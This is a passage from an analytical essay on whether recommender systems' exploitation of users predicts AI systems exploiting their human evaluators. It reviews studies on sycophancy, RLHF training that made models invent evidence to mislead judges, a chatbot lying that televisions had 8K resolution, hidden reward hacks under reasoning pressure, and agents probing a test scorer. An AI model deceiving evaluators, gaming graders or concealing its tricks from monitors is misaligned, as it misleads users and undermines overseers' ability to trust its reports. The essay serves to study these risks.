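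The simulation can't show how often or how strongly this happens on deployed platforms. Carroll and colleagues chose a set-up in which the system would act on its incentive, and they acknowledge that not every real setting will be like this. They also supplied the rule by which users' preferences changed, and they acknowledge that real people are more complicated. Finally, the recommender only had to plan over a short simulated interaction. Changing someone's tastes over a year would be harder to optimize for because the feedback would be slow and noisy, as it was for return visits.

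An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, provides evidence of lasting change in real people. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports on nearly 5,000 active American users who were randomly assigned to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12. Switching the algorithm off for people who were already using it had no comparable effect on their opinions.

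The asymmetry probably arises because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was gone. An experiment that removes a recommender can therefore find little effect even if the recommender has already changed its users. This makes the results of a large study in 2020 less reassuring. In that study, Facebook and Instagram users switched to chronological feeds, and their political attitudes didn't detectably change.

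The X experiment is weaker evidence for Russell's claim that algorithms change preferences to get more clicks. It didn't test whether the shift in opinion made anyone easier to engage, and people may have changed their views because they saw different information. Neither party loyalty nor hostility towards the other party changed significantly. About a quarter of participants had chosen the chronological feed before the study, and they may respond differently from other users.

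### Can evaluators learn faster than users?

Recommender users typically see the same kind of misleading format many times, but an evaluator's first encounter with one may decide the outcome. Suppose a format fools people 60% of the time at first, and the rate falls toward 10% as they get used to it, with the excess over 10% halving every 20 exposures. Over 1,000 exposures, it fools the average user about 11.5% of the time. Using that average to predict an evaluator's first judgment would understate the risk about fivefold.

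A company can help its evaluators learn to recognize a system's tricks sooner, in ways that a platform's users can't arrange for themselves. It can collect examples of tricks that have worked, train its evaluators on them and tell everyone when somebody discovers a new one. It can also rotate evaluators to limit what a system can learn about any one of them. But rotation replaces experienced people with new ones, so evaluators may more often be seeing a trick for the first time.

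To learn from experience, evaluators also need to see evidence against their own judgments. Suppose an evaluator thinks a program is 60% likely to be correct, and knows that a faulty version would still pass 80% of possible tests. An AI system reports ten tests, all of which the program passed. If the system chose the tests at random, the evaluator should now be 93% confident, because a faulty program would pass all ten only 11% of the time. But a system that searches for passing tests can find ten for either version, so its report should not change the evaluator's confidence. An evaluator who doesn't realize the system searched for passing tests will become more confident with every such report.

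Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show mathematically that even a perfectly rational person can become a worse judge with more experience of a sycophantic assistant. If the assistant picks examples that fit the person's hypothesis and the person treats them as representative, the person is likely to grow more confident in the hypothesis even when it is false.

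The best available test of warnings as a remedy is discouraging. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real dispute from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label during the conversation, and a second saw a banner saying only that the chatbot was AI. A third saw a warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth saw that warning with a further sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

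The two explicit warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective, by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. But they didn't reliably change how right people felt they were in the dispute or how willing they were to repair the relationship, so people were still about as likely to accept the chatbot's view of them.

This result doesn't rule out a small benefit. The 95% confidence intervals are consistent with the explicit warnings reducing people's belief that they were in the right by up to about 0.2 standard deviations, which is more than the 0.15 the researchers had set as the smallest effect of interest. The evidence on repairing the relationship is firmer, since the interval for the strongest warning excludes any improvement above 0.09. Every participant talked to the flattering model, so the experiment also didn't measure how much influence a warning could have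 removed.

The participants were seeking advice about their own quarrels and had a personal reason to believe the flattery. Someone checking a stranger's code has less reason to want it to be correct. A general warning is also less useful than an example that shows exactly where an earlier report hid its error. But Ibrahim and colleagues cite other research with similar results. In political discussions, warnings failed to stop a sycophantic AI from making people overconfident. In a 2025 experiment by Puppart and Aru, a short lesson in AI literacy did not reduce people's over-reliance on incorrect recommendations from ChatGPT.

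None of these experiments had evaluators practise on known tricks, with feedback after each attempt on whether they were right, as a careful company would. Google's users got something like this feedback whenever they clicked on an ad, and they did learn. A banner gives people a reason to be suspicious but no practice in telling good answers from bad ones.

### Correcting for adaptation

The recommender record probably understates how well a new trick would work on an evaluator who has never seen it. In one test at Pinterest, adding badges to the app raised daily users by 7% soon after the experiment began, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. The first response was almost three times the lasting one, which gives a sense of how large the understatement could be. This is a single case, though, and the effects of most changes to a ranker may fade much less. Short A/B tests also tend to include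 too many heavy users, who have had the most practice with whatever the platform does.

When influence builds slowly, the modest results of short tests are also weaker evidence that people resist it than they appear to be, but for a different reason. Effects on habits can keep growing after a test ends, and the experiment on X suggests that some effects on opinions persist after the algorithm is removed.

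Both corrections weaken the reassuring inference but do little to strengthen the alarming one. Clickbait seems to lose some of its value as people get used to it, and a company that finds a trick can teach all its evaluators about it far faster than millions of users could learn separately. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o within days, long before most users could have adapted to it. But a company can respond this way only after somebody notices the trick. Until then, its evaluators may be less prepared for it than users of a ten-year-old app are for that app's tricks.

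## Other differences, including those that make recommenders the stronger case

Most of the differences so far suggest that the record of recommenders understates how far an AI system could exploit its evaluators, but others suggest that it overstates this. People who use a video app aren't looking for its mistakes, and nobody can prove that an evening of watching videos was a mistake in the way that a failed test proves a program wrong. In these respects users are easier to exploit than evaluators. This makes recommenders the stronger case of software exploiting people, and any harm they have done may overstate the danger to evaluators.

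### Attention and approval

A rise in watch time doesn't necessarily involve exploitation, since someone who watches videos for an hour may have wanted to, whereas an evaluator who approves a bad output has always made a mistake.

This makes engagement figures hard to use for either inference, even when the gains are small. A new ranker might raise watch time by 3% by showing more clickbait and lower it by 2% because the videos are worse, so the A/B test would show a gain of about 1%.

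Evaluators' approvals are often easier to check than users' engagement. A mistaken approval can become apparent when a program crashes, a cited article turns out not to exist, or a customer with a confirmed booking arrives to find no ticket. A company can also plant errors in some of the work and count how many its evaluators miss. A recommender platform can't run the same test because it doesn't know which videos would waste a particular person's time.

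Checking some approvals can change what training rewards. Suppose an AI system has failed at a task. An honest report of the failure wins approval 30% of the time, a false report of success wins it 80% of the time, and each approval earns a reward of 1. The company audits a share c of the approved reports. Whenever an audit finds that a report was false, the company replaces the reward with a penalty of L. If audits always find the error, the expected reward for a false report is

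0.8 × [1 − c(1 + L)]

Honesty earns more when c(1 + L) is above 0.625, where c is the share of approved reports the company audits and L is the penalty on top of losing the reward. If the company only cancels the reward (L = 0), it has to audit more than 62.5% of approved reports. With a penalty of 9, it has to audit more than 6.25%.

The calculation depends on auditors finding the errors. If they find only half of them, the company has to audit twice as many reports. If they never find a certain kind of error, no penalty will discourage it, and training will favour it over the kinds they do find. Similarly, the filtered chatbot in the booking experiment switched to a tactic that was harder to detect.

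How much this difference helps evaluators therefore depends on the task. If a computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, a person only has to confirm that the theorem is the one the company wanted. Nobody can check a ten-year business plan that way, and approval of the plan is almost as hard to score as an hour of viewing. Timing also matters, because an audit that finds a flaw in a safety system after an accident is too late for the people involved.

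### A person at leisure and a person at work

Someone who opens a video app usually has no task and nothing to look out for. An evaluator is at work, has instructions, and may have software that runs the code under review. But evaluators may also have a quota to meet, barely know the subject, or be given an answer too long to read properly.

Several human evaluators can also check the same work. Suppose each reviewer misses a certain kind of error 40% of the time, and the company accepts work only if three reviewers all approve it. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the error 6.4% of the time (0.4³). But suppose 20% of these errors are so well disguised that everyone misses them, and each reviewer independently misses 25% of the rest. Each reviewer still misses 40% overall, but all three now miss about 21% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25³). Training against such a panel rewards the errors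 that everyone misses, so the benefit of adding reviewers may shrink as training continues.

### Written critiques

Some of the best evidence that evaluators can be helped comes from OpenAI, where Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to point out flaws in short summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*). Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game.

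The researchers asked people to find flaws in summaries, with or without critiques from a model. People with critiques found about 50% more flaws. Some of the summaries came from writers who had deliberately tried to mislead, and for these the critiques helped people find the intended flaw 50% more often. Most of the flaws that people reported with help came directly from the model's critiques.

Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticize, but they also wrote more helpful critiques. This is encouraging because it suggests that the help evaluators receive can improve along with the system they are evaluating. However, the critiques still left out some of what the models could detect. Saunders and colleagues compared how well each model could tell good answers from flawed ones with how well it could explain the flaws, and found no clear trend of the gap narrowing as models grew.

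Finding flaws is also only part of an evaluator's job. Someone who finds 50% more flaws may not make better decisions about which answers to approve, particularly if most of the extra flaws are minor. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) points out that the tasks in this experiment were simple compared with problems that need deep expertise. It provides expert-checked solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, an invented language, with the errors marked. On some of these sets, experts were better at finding the errors than the best models tested, so a critic model can be weaker than the specialist it is supposed to help.

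### Confirmation bias in people checking AI answers

Evaluators usually know the AI system's answer before they start checking it. If they also expect the system to be right, they may notice evidence for its answer more readily than evidence against it, a tendency called confirmation bias. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on this problem, in which participants knew that the model was usually but not always right.

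The first experiment had 192 participants from an online research site. Each got four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban grammar. They gave an answer, questioned a GPT-3.5 model for as long as they liked, and then answered again. The model's original answers were right on three of each person's four questions.

Participants improved greatly, from being right 55% of the time before the conversation to 71% afterwards, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's original answers. They showed some discernment, since a typical conversation multiplied the odds they gave the model's original answer by about 4.5 when it was right and about 2.2 when it was wrong. A judge who could reliably recognize the errors would have lowered the odds when the answer was wrong.

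Half the participants first read arguments from the model for both options. This made no significant difference to their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions where the model's original answer was wrong. The researchers also read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer despite the model's error. In 20, the model had switched to the right answer. In 40, the participant had got the model to contradict itself or pieced together the answer from several replies. Cross-examination can therefore help people find the right answer, but looking for contradictions is little help against a system that gives the same wrong answer consistently.

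People had much better working conditions in the second experiment. The researchers hired 106 freelancers who had already done a short version of the task carefully, and paid them $17.50 for each of 48 questions. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of the participants also got a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research.

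Accuracy was 74% without the list and 73% with it. After their research, participants were no more accurate than someone who had accepted every answer unread. They also became more confident in GPT-4's answers as they researched, even when the answers were wrong. A bonus of $15 per correct answer, offered to the second wave of participants, didn't prevent this.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident in an answer's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. For example, a wrong answer about surgery might state three true facts before its one mistake. Someone who confirms the three facts has learned very little about the mistake, but may feel that the answer has passed a thorough check.

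The guided research may have failed because the guidance was poor. Experts judged that only about 40% of the model's suggested questions would help a non-expert. More time might not have helped much, since few people in the second wave went beyond 20 minutes even though they were allowed to.

Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer, and they were right 73% of the time. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, while another two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the answers held anyone back, but the range of scores suggests that a company could gain a lot by choosing its evaluators well.

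### Help that hides the model's mistakes

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026), a larger comparison, found that help can make evaluators worse at the most important part of their job. The researchers collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions, conversations in which a model might be lying, and plans that might be unsafe for an AI agent to carry out. Three people judged each item, and the researchers used the most common answer.

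Without help, these groups were right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. They often made different mistakes. On 12.7% of all items, the groups were right and Sonnet was wrong, so a perfect method of choosing between their answers would have been right on 78.0%.

The researchers then showed people up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and with a short reason for each. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the results per 1,000 items show changes that don't appear in the average.

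| Items, per 1,000 | Right without help | Right with Sonnet's candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 653 that Sonnet got right | 498 | about 546 |
| 347 that Sonnet got wrong | 127 | about 71 |
| All 1,000 | 625 | 617 |

With help, people agreed with more of Sonnet's correct answers, but their accuracy on the items it got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. In a second kind of help, Google's Gemini divided the task into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about. This raised overall accuracy to 64.5%, but accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

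People without help judged unsafe plans correctly 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% for those who saw candidate answers and 84.9% for those who had the divided task. A company that tracked only overall accuracy could divide the task, see a small improvement and not notice that its evaluators were approving more unsafe plans.

Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons are observational, so they don't show that the help caused the drop. The error counts also come from answers each model gave on its own, which could differ from the advice a particular person saw. Still, the pattern appeared with two models and two kinds of help.

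These results may differ so much from those for written critiques because of the form of help. A critique identifies a specific flaw that the evaluator can look for in the text, while a candidate answer gives the evaluator something to agree with. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they received search results and evidence without the model's verdict.

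None of these experiments compares evaluators with people scrolling through a feed, so they can't show how much harder evaluators are to exploit. Instructions, pay and time to check very likely make some difference. But people with 20 minutes and an internet connection still missed many of GPT-4's wrong answers, which were ordinary mistakes, not attempts to deceive, so evaluators' advantage is smaller than their working conditions suggest. Separate experiments, in which models have learned to make their answers misleading, test this more directly.

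### What the system knows about its grader

A ranking model's inputs describe users and videos, but not normally the test that will decide whether the company keeps the model. The model would therefore rank the videos in the same order whether or not its engineers planned to check the results for clickbait. A language model can use information about how its output will be checked, as in the earlier example of a model that polishes the only part its reviewer will read.

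Capable systems already put effort into finding out how their work will be scored. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. It concludes that they seemed mainly to want to understand the test's automated scorer, not to steal the answers. The scorer was software, so the incident is evidence that such systems will investigate a grader, but not that they can fool a human one.

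A language model's knowledge also gives the company some advantages that a ranking model doesn't offer. Engineers can tell it to report its failures, and they can often read the reasoning it writes before it answers, which might reveal a plan to mislead a grader. The second advantage is easily lost, though. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run in which pressure on a model's written reasoning raised the share of unmentioned reward hacks (ways of scoring well without doing the task properly) from 11% to 36%. The model needn't have planned this, because penalizing mentions of a trick in training can make the model mention it less without making the model use it less.

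In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports findings that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If that holds for work that people judge, the risk from current models is lower than older results suggest. Even then, recommenders wouldn't be a better guide, because whether a language model uses what it knows about its grader depends on its training, and no ranking model has had that knowledge.

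### Years of trials, within limits

Recommenders have had far more practice on people than any AI system has had with its evaluators. If such a large search finds no tactic with a very large effect, that is evidence that such tactics are rare. Suppose a platform has tried 10,000 different tactics and none has had a very large effect. If each was an independent draw from the same pool, the platform can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 tactics in that pool have such an effect, by the statistical "rule of three" (3 divided by the number of trials, when none has succeeded).

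That supports the reassuring inference, but only for tactics like the ones the platform tried. A system that chooses its tactics by reasoning about a particular evaluator is choosing from a different set.

The platforms also held their recommenders back. They have rules about what they will recommend, and many ask some users whether a post was worth their time, then train a model to predict the answer for everyone else. Suppose a ranker scores each video as

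expected minutes + w × predicted chance that the viewer will call it worthwhile

One video holds people for 6 minutes on average and has a 20% chance of seeming worthwhile, while another holds them for 5 minutes and has a 70% chance. With no weight on seeming worthwhile (w = 0), the ranker puts the first video on top. Once w is above 2, it ranks the second higher, which reduces average viewing by a minute. A company that uses w = 3 therefore passes up some of the most engaging choices, and its engagement figures understate what it could have achieved by pursuing engagement alone.

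Viewing rose only slightly when Facebook removed some of its quality controls for some users, which suggests that the effect on viewing wouldn't be enormous without restraint. But other limits remained, and creators who still faced the controls elsewhere had little reason to make new clickbait for that group. They might have behaved differently if Facebook had dropped the controls for everyone.

AI companies also restrain their systems, so the size of the correction for restraint depends on the AI system. The correction is small if the developer limits its model about as strictly as a platform limits its ranker, and larger if the developer rewards little besides approval.

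### The differences so far

In this table, "understates" means the risk to evaluators is probably higher than recommenders' effects on users would suggest, and "overstates" means it is probably lower. The last column gives the confidence in that direction, not in the size of the effect, which is mostly unknown.

| Difference | Direction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Averages over many people, or one person's verdict | Understates if the system knows who will judge it; little effect if evaluators are anonymous | High |
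| Speed and clarity of feedback | Understates for influence that builds up over weeks; little effect for immediate reactions | Medium |
| Choosing existing items, or composing text | Understates, mainly for text written for one reader | Medium to high |
| Adaptation by the person | Understates for tricks that are new to the evaluator; overstates once the company has identified a trick and trained people to spot it | Medium |
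| Attention, or approval | Overstates where someone can check the work; little effect where nobody can | High for work that is easy to check, low otherwise |
| Working conditions and aids | Overstates, but less if the evaluator lacks expertise or the aid supplies answers to agree with | Low to medium |
| Knowledge of people and of the grader | Understates, increasingly so for more capable systems | Medium to high |
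| Scale of past trials | Makes the record better evidence that simple, widely effective tricks are rare; adds little about tactics chosen by reasoning | Medium |
| Restraint by platforms | Understates if the AI system's developer restrains it less than platforms restrained their recommenders | Low to medium |

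## What experiments on human judges show directly

Researchers have also tested directly how people judge what AI systems write. These experiments don't depend on the analogy with recommenders, so they can be used to check it. Where the recommender record is a good guide, the experimental results should roughly match what we would expect from it.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

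Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained small language models with RLHF on two tasks and paid people to judge the models' output from before and after training. In the reading task, the model got a question about a long passage, chose one of two answers and argued for it. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve a competition-style problem.

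The reading model was trained against one of two reward models. One learned from people's judgments of similar answers and arguments, the other from data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare replies from two chatbots. Programming had too few human judgments to train a reward model. People in a pilot checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest of the roughly 34 tests that came with each problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the judges' verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between judges.

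The reading judges were 35 experienced readers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes per question and could refer to the passage. The programming judges were ten engineering and computer science students, who had ten minutes per question and could run each program on their own tests. Judges earned more money for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the original model or the trained one.

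| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | After RLHF | Rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

These figures cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. The readers ended up approving more than half of these wrong answers, which is worse than chance. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while the outputs became barely more correct. Between 71% and 90% of judges, depending on the setting, made more errors after the model was trained, so a few gullible judges can't explain the result. The judges didn't put in less effort either, as the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work.

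Both reading models invented evidence. The original model's inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and some of its arguments switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model invented statistics and quotations that fitted its answer, and it defended that answer throughout. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, which led the judges to rely more on their own tests. One faulty program passed all four tests that a judge wrote for it but only 27% of the full set.

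As a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actual correctness. False approvals then rose much less, which suggests that the flawed reward was responsible, rather than reinforcement learning itself. However, the reading model trained this way generally gave unconvincing explanations, and judges often chose "unsure". *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) reports a similar trade-off in school mathematics between a model's performance and how easily people can check its solutions.

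### The stories the model never saw

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that major bugs may explain much of that paper's result. They had meant to build on the experiment, but when they reran the reading task, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others.

The cause was probably in the code, which cut every passage to 482 tokens, from an average of about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and most no longer contained enough to answer the questions. The model could only guess and then defend its guess. The reward model received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the passage, so it couldn't penalize a wrong guess and could reward an argument only for sounding right.

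Chandna and colleagues then fixed the version of the reading task that used the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a language model that could read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose along with the reward. It had fallen somewhat when they reran the original set-up.

They also withheld the missing text again while keeping the newer model and the reasoning. Accuracy dropped a lot, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original decline. The older model or its lack of reasoning must have contributed, so the original result looks fragile in more than one way.

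The re-examination has gaps too. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun the human study, so nobody knows how often judges would approve the repaired model's wrong answers. They also repaired only one of the three settings. In the programming task, they found that about 30% of the problem descriptions had lost their endings, but said they would be somewhat surprised if the faults explained most of the effect there. The three researchers accept that the general risk is real and that companies' systems have already learned from user feedback to mislead people. Carroll had also worked on the experiment in which a chatbot learned to exploit 2% of its simulated users.

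Wen and colleagues replied that popular training software often cuts long texts, and that companies with less computing power than the leading labs may still have this problem. They said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. They still describe the deception as unintended, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

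The reply is stronger on the reward model than on the language model. The judges had three minutes for a passage of about 3,800 words, so at 240 words a minute they could read less than a fifth of it. A reward model that can't consult the passage is more limited than they were but still resembles them. A language model that can't consult it is much harder to defend, because a company that wants answers about a document will normally let its model read the document.

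### What survives

The human measurements are still valid, since people did approve many more wrong outputs after the training, whatever made the training turn out as it did. But the 24-point rise is no longer a usable estimate of how ordinary RLHF affects a reader's judgment.

The experiments still show that when a model can't find the right answer and its reward can't detect a wrong one, training can make the model's arguments more convincing to people as well as to the reward model. The effect on people was not guaranteed, because optimizing hard against a reward model often produces text that no person would like. The same two conditions may hold whenever a system works at the edge of its ability for someone who can't check the result.

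A separate experiment suggests that training on ratings can lead a model to mislead evaluators even when it has the correct information. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots as shop assistants that could see a table of every product's features and prices. The customer, played by a larger language model, couldn't see the table. Training on ratings given straight after the conversation steadily raised satisfaction while the customer's actual benefit fell. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution. None of the three on offer had it, but the trained assistant said that two of them did.

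A customer who buys nothing gets a score of 0, and one who buys an unsuitable product gets −1. One who buys a suitable product gets a positive score, which is higher the closer the price is to that of the cheapest suitable product. If nothing in the shop is suitable, an honest answer leaves the customer with 0 and a lie that leads to a sale leaves them with −1, but the customer is happier with the lie just after the conversation. When Liang and colleagues showed the simulated customer the outcome of the purchase before asking for a rating, training improved both the customer's real benefit and their satisfaction.

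*Machine Bullshit* (2025) likewise reports that, in a marketplace test, RLHF raised the share of replies with a perfect rating to more than 80% and made four kinds of misleading language more common, including unverified claims and paltering (saying true things that give a false impression).

The recommender record gave reason to expect the direction of these results, but not a rise of 18 or 24 points. Rankers promoted clickbait when they were rewarded for clicks, and these models produced convincing errors when they were rewarded for approval. But published gains from changes to a mature ranker are usually below 1%. Part of that gap comes from the baselines. Wen and colleagues' baseline reading model had learned its task from only 531 examples and had never been optimized for approval, so the fairer comparison is with a recommender's first few months, for which there are no comparable public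 figures.

### Judges who have no way to check

Most AI output that people approve comes from systems that weren't trained on those people's particular weaknesses. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether ordinary explanations are enough to mislead. They gave people who had finished high school eight problems each from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with an AI answer to each problem, half of them wrong. Participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem, and they earned a small bonus for each answer they judged correctly.

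The published accuracy figures imply the following rates of acceptance.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| An explanation of why the answer is right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Each group had only 25 people, who together made about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so a difference of five or six points could easily be chance. The evidence for the rise in acceptance of right answers is stronger. If one-sided explanations do make people more likely to accept wrong answers, the effect here is much smaller than the one Wen and colleagues measured after training, but the tasks and the people differ too much to attribute the whole gap to training.

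A larger study also supports the benefit of hearing both sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about obscure scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. When two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the researchers' stand-in for RLHF, where a single copy argued for one answer, accuracy did not really change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

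That flat result doesn't show whether people resisted false arguments. The lone persuader was assigned the true answer in some sessions and the false one in others. Average accuracy would have stayed the same if people had ignored the persuader, or if they had followed it in every session, because the gains from true arguments would have offset the losses from false ones. For a system trained on approval, the relevant measure is how often the false side wins, which average accuracy doesn't show.

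In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants first answered 30 tricky questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that argued for an assigned answer. The chatbot always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong one with others.

When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a reliable chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and an unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, a chatbot that had been wrong every time still persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had always been right. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. Participants trusted the chatbot from the beginning rather than gaining trust slowly, and only evidence of its mistakes reduced that trust.

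Google's users learned from bad ads to click less. Jones and colleagues found the same kind of learning in people who judge arguments, as the recommender evidence would lead us to expect, but it disappeared without feedback. Evaluators seldom find out about subtle errors afterwards, so the result without feedback applies to those errors.

Evaluators may also hold many of their preferences loosely. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had people choose between unfamiliar texts and then secretly swapped some of their choices. People failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Someone who misses a swap probably had no firm reason for their original choice, and a small push might have changed it, though Wu didn't test the effect of such a push.

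### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Trials of political persuasion are much larger than any of these studies. They measure something other than false approval, but in both cases one person reads rich, newly written text and responds soon afterwards.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to change the opinions of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model for about nine minutes, and rated it again. Control groups had no persuasive conversation. The table shows how many points on that scale each change the researchers made added to the effect.

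| Change | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | +3.50 |
| Conversation with GPT-4o in place of a 200-word message by it | +2.94 |
| A reward model picks the replies, open-weight models | +2.32 |
| An instruction to supply facts and evidence | +2.29 |
| A reward model picks the replies, commercial models | +0.63 |
| Personal information about the participant | +0.43 |

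The setups in the rows with a reward model are the closest in this literature to a recommender. The researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, then used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn (best-of-n sampling). This worked well with open-weight models. It raised the effect of a small one, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to about 9, which matched a far larger commercial model. It added little with commercial models, possibly because their candidate replies were too alike to offer much choice.

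Someone who knew the YouTube experiments might have predicted this pattern, in which choosing among candidates adds a lot to a weak baseline and little to a strong one. But the newer version of GPT-4o, which was trained differently from the older one but is the same size as far as is known, gained more than any method of choosing replies. Experiments on choosing among candidates couldn't have revealed that gain.

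Gains in persuasion also came with losses in accuracy. Using the reward model to pick replies lowered the share of accurate claims from open-weight models by 2.2 percentage points, and the newer GPT-4o's share was 12.5 points below the older one's. The false claims look like a by-product of the gains in persuasion rather than a cause, because when the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive.

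### Personalization adds little, at least of this kind

The effect of personal information is the hardest result to reconcile with the evidence from recommenders. Recommenders depend on knowing each user, which suggests that a persuader would also gain a lot from knowing each person it tries to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalizing, in which the models or their reward models received the participant's initial rating, a written explanation of it and, in the more elaborate versions, nine facts such as age, gender and party. None of the three increased persuasion by as much as 1 point.

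The likely reason is that a recommender has to find out what each person wants, while a persuader starts with a conclusion, and the facts that support it seem to work on most people. Other researchers have found larger effects from personalization. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues in which messages fitted to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and describes the overall findings as conflicting.

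This evidence should lower expectations of how much an AI system gains from knowing its reviewer, but for three reasons it should lower them by less than the 0.43 points suggest.

- The models without personal information could still respond to what people wrote. The trial measured the value of a profile on top of a conversation, and the conversation itself was worth about 3 points more than a fixed message.
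- As with A/B tests, the average could hide a susceptible minority. If 2% of participants accounted for the whole effect, personal information would have moved each of them by about 21 points.
- Age and party say little about how somebody checks work. The programming model in the experiment by Wen and colleagues exploited a habit that its judges had in common, which was to run a few simple tests. A reviewer's habits may be worth far more to a system than the reviewer's personality, and the persuasion trials gave the models no information of that kind.

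### Chatbots against expert persuaders

A year later, a team with several of the same members compared AI with people who persuade professionally or in competitions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

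The AI systems still moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. Then 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. This narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. The gap closed only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, with about 50 words per message and a delay of a minute and a half. Without those limits, the AI averaged 294 words per message and replied almost at once.

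The amount of information seems to explain most of the advantage. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the persuasive effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

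In a separate test, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21p compared with an unrelated chat, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 7p. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years.

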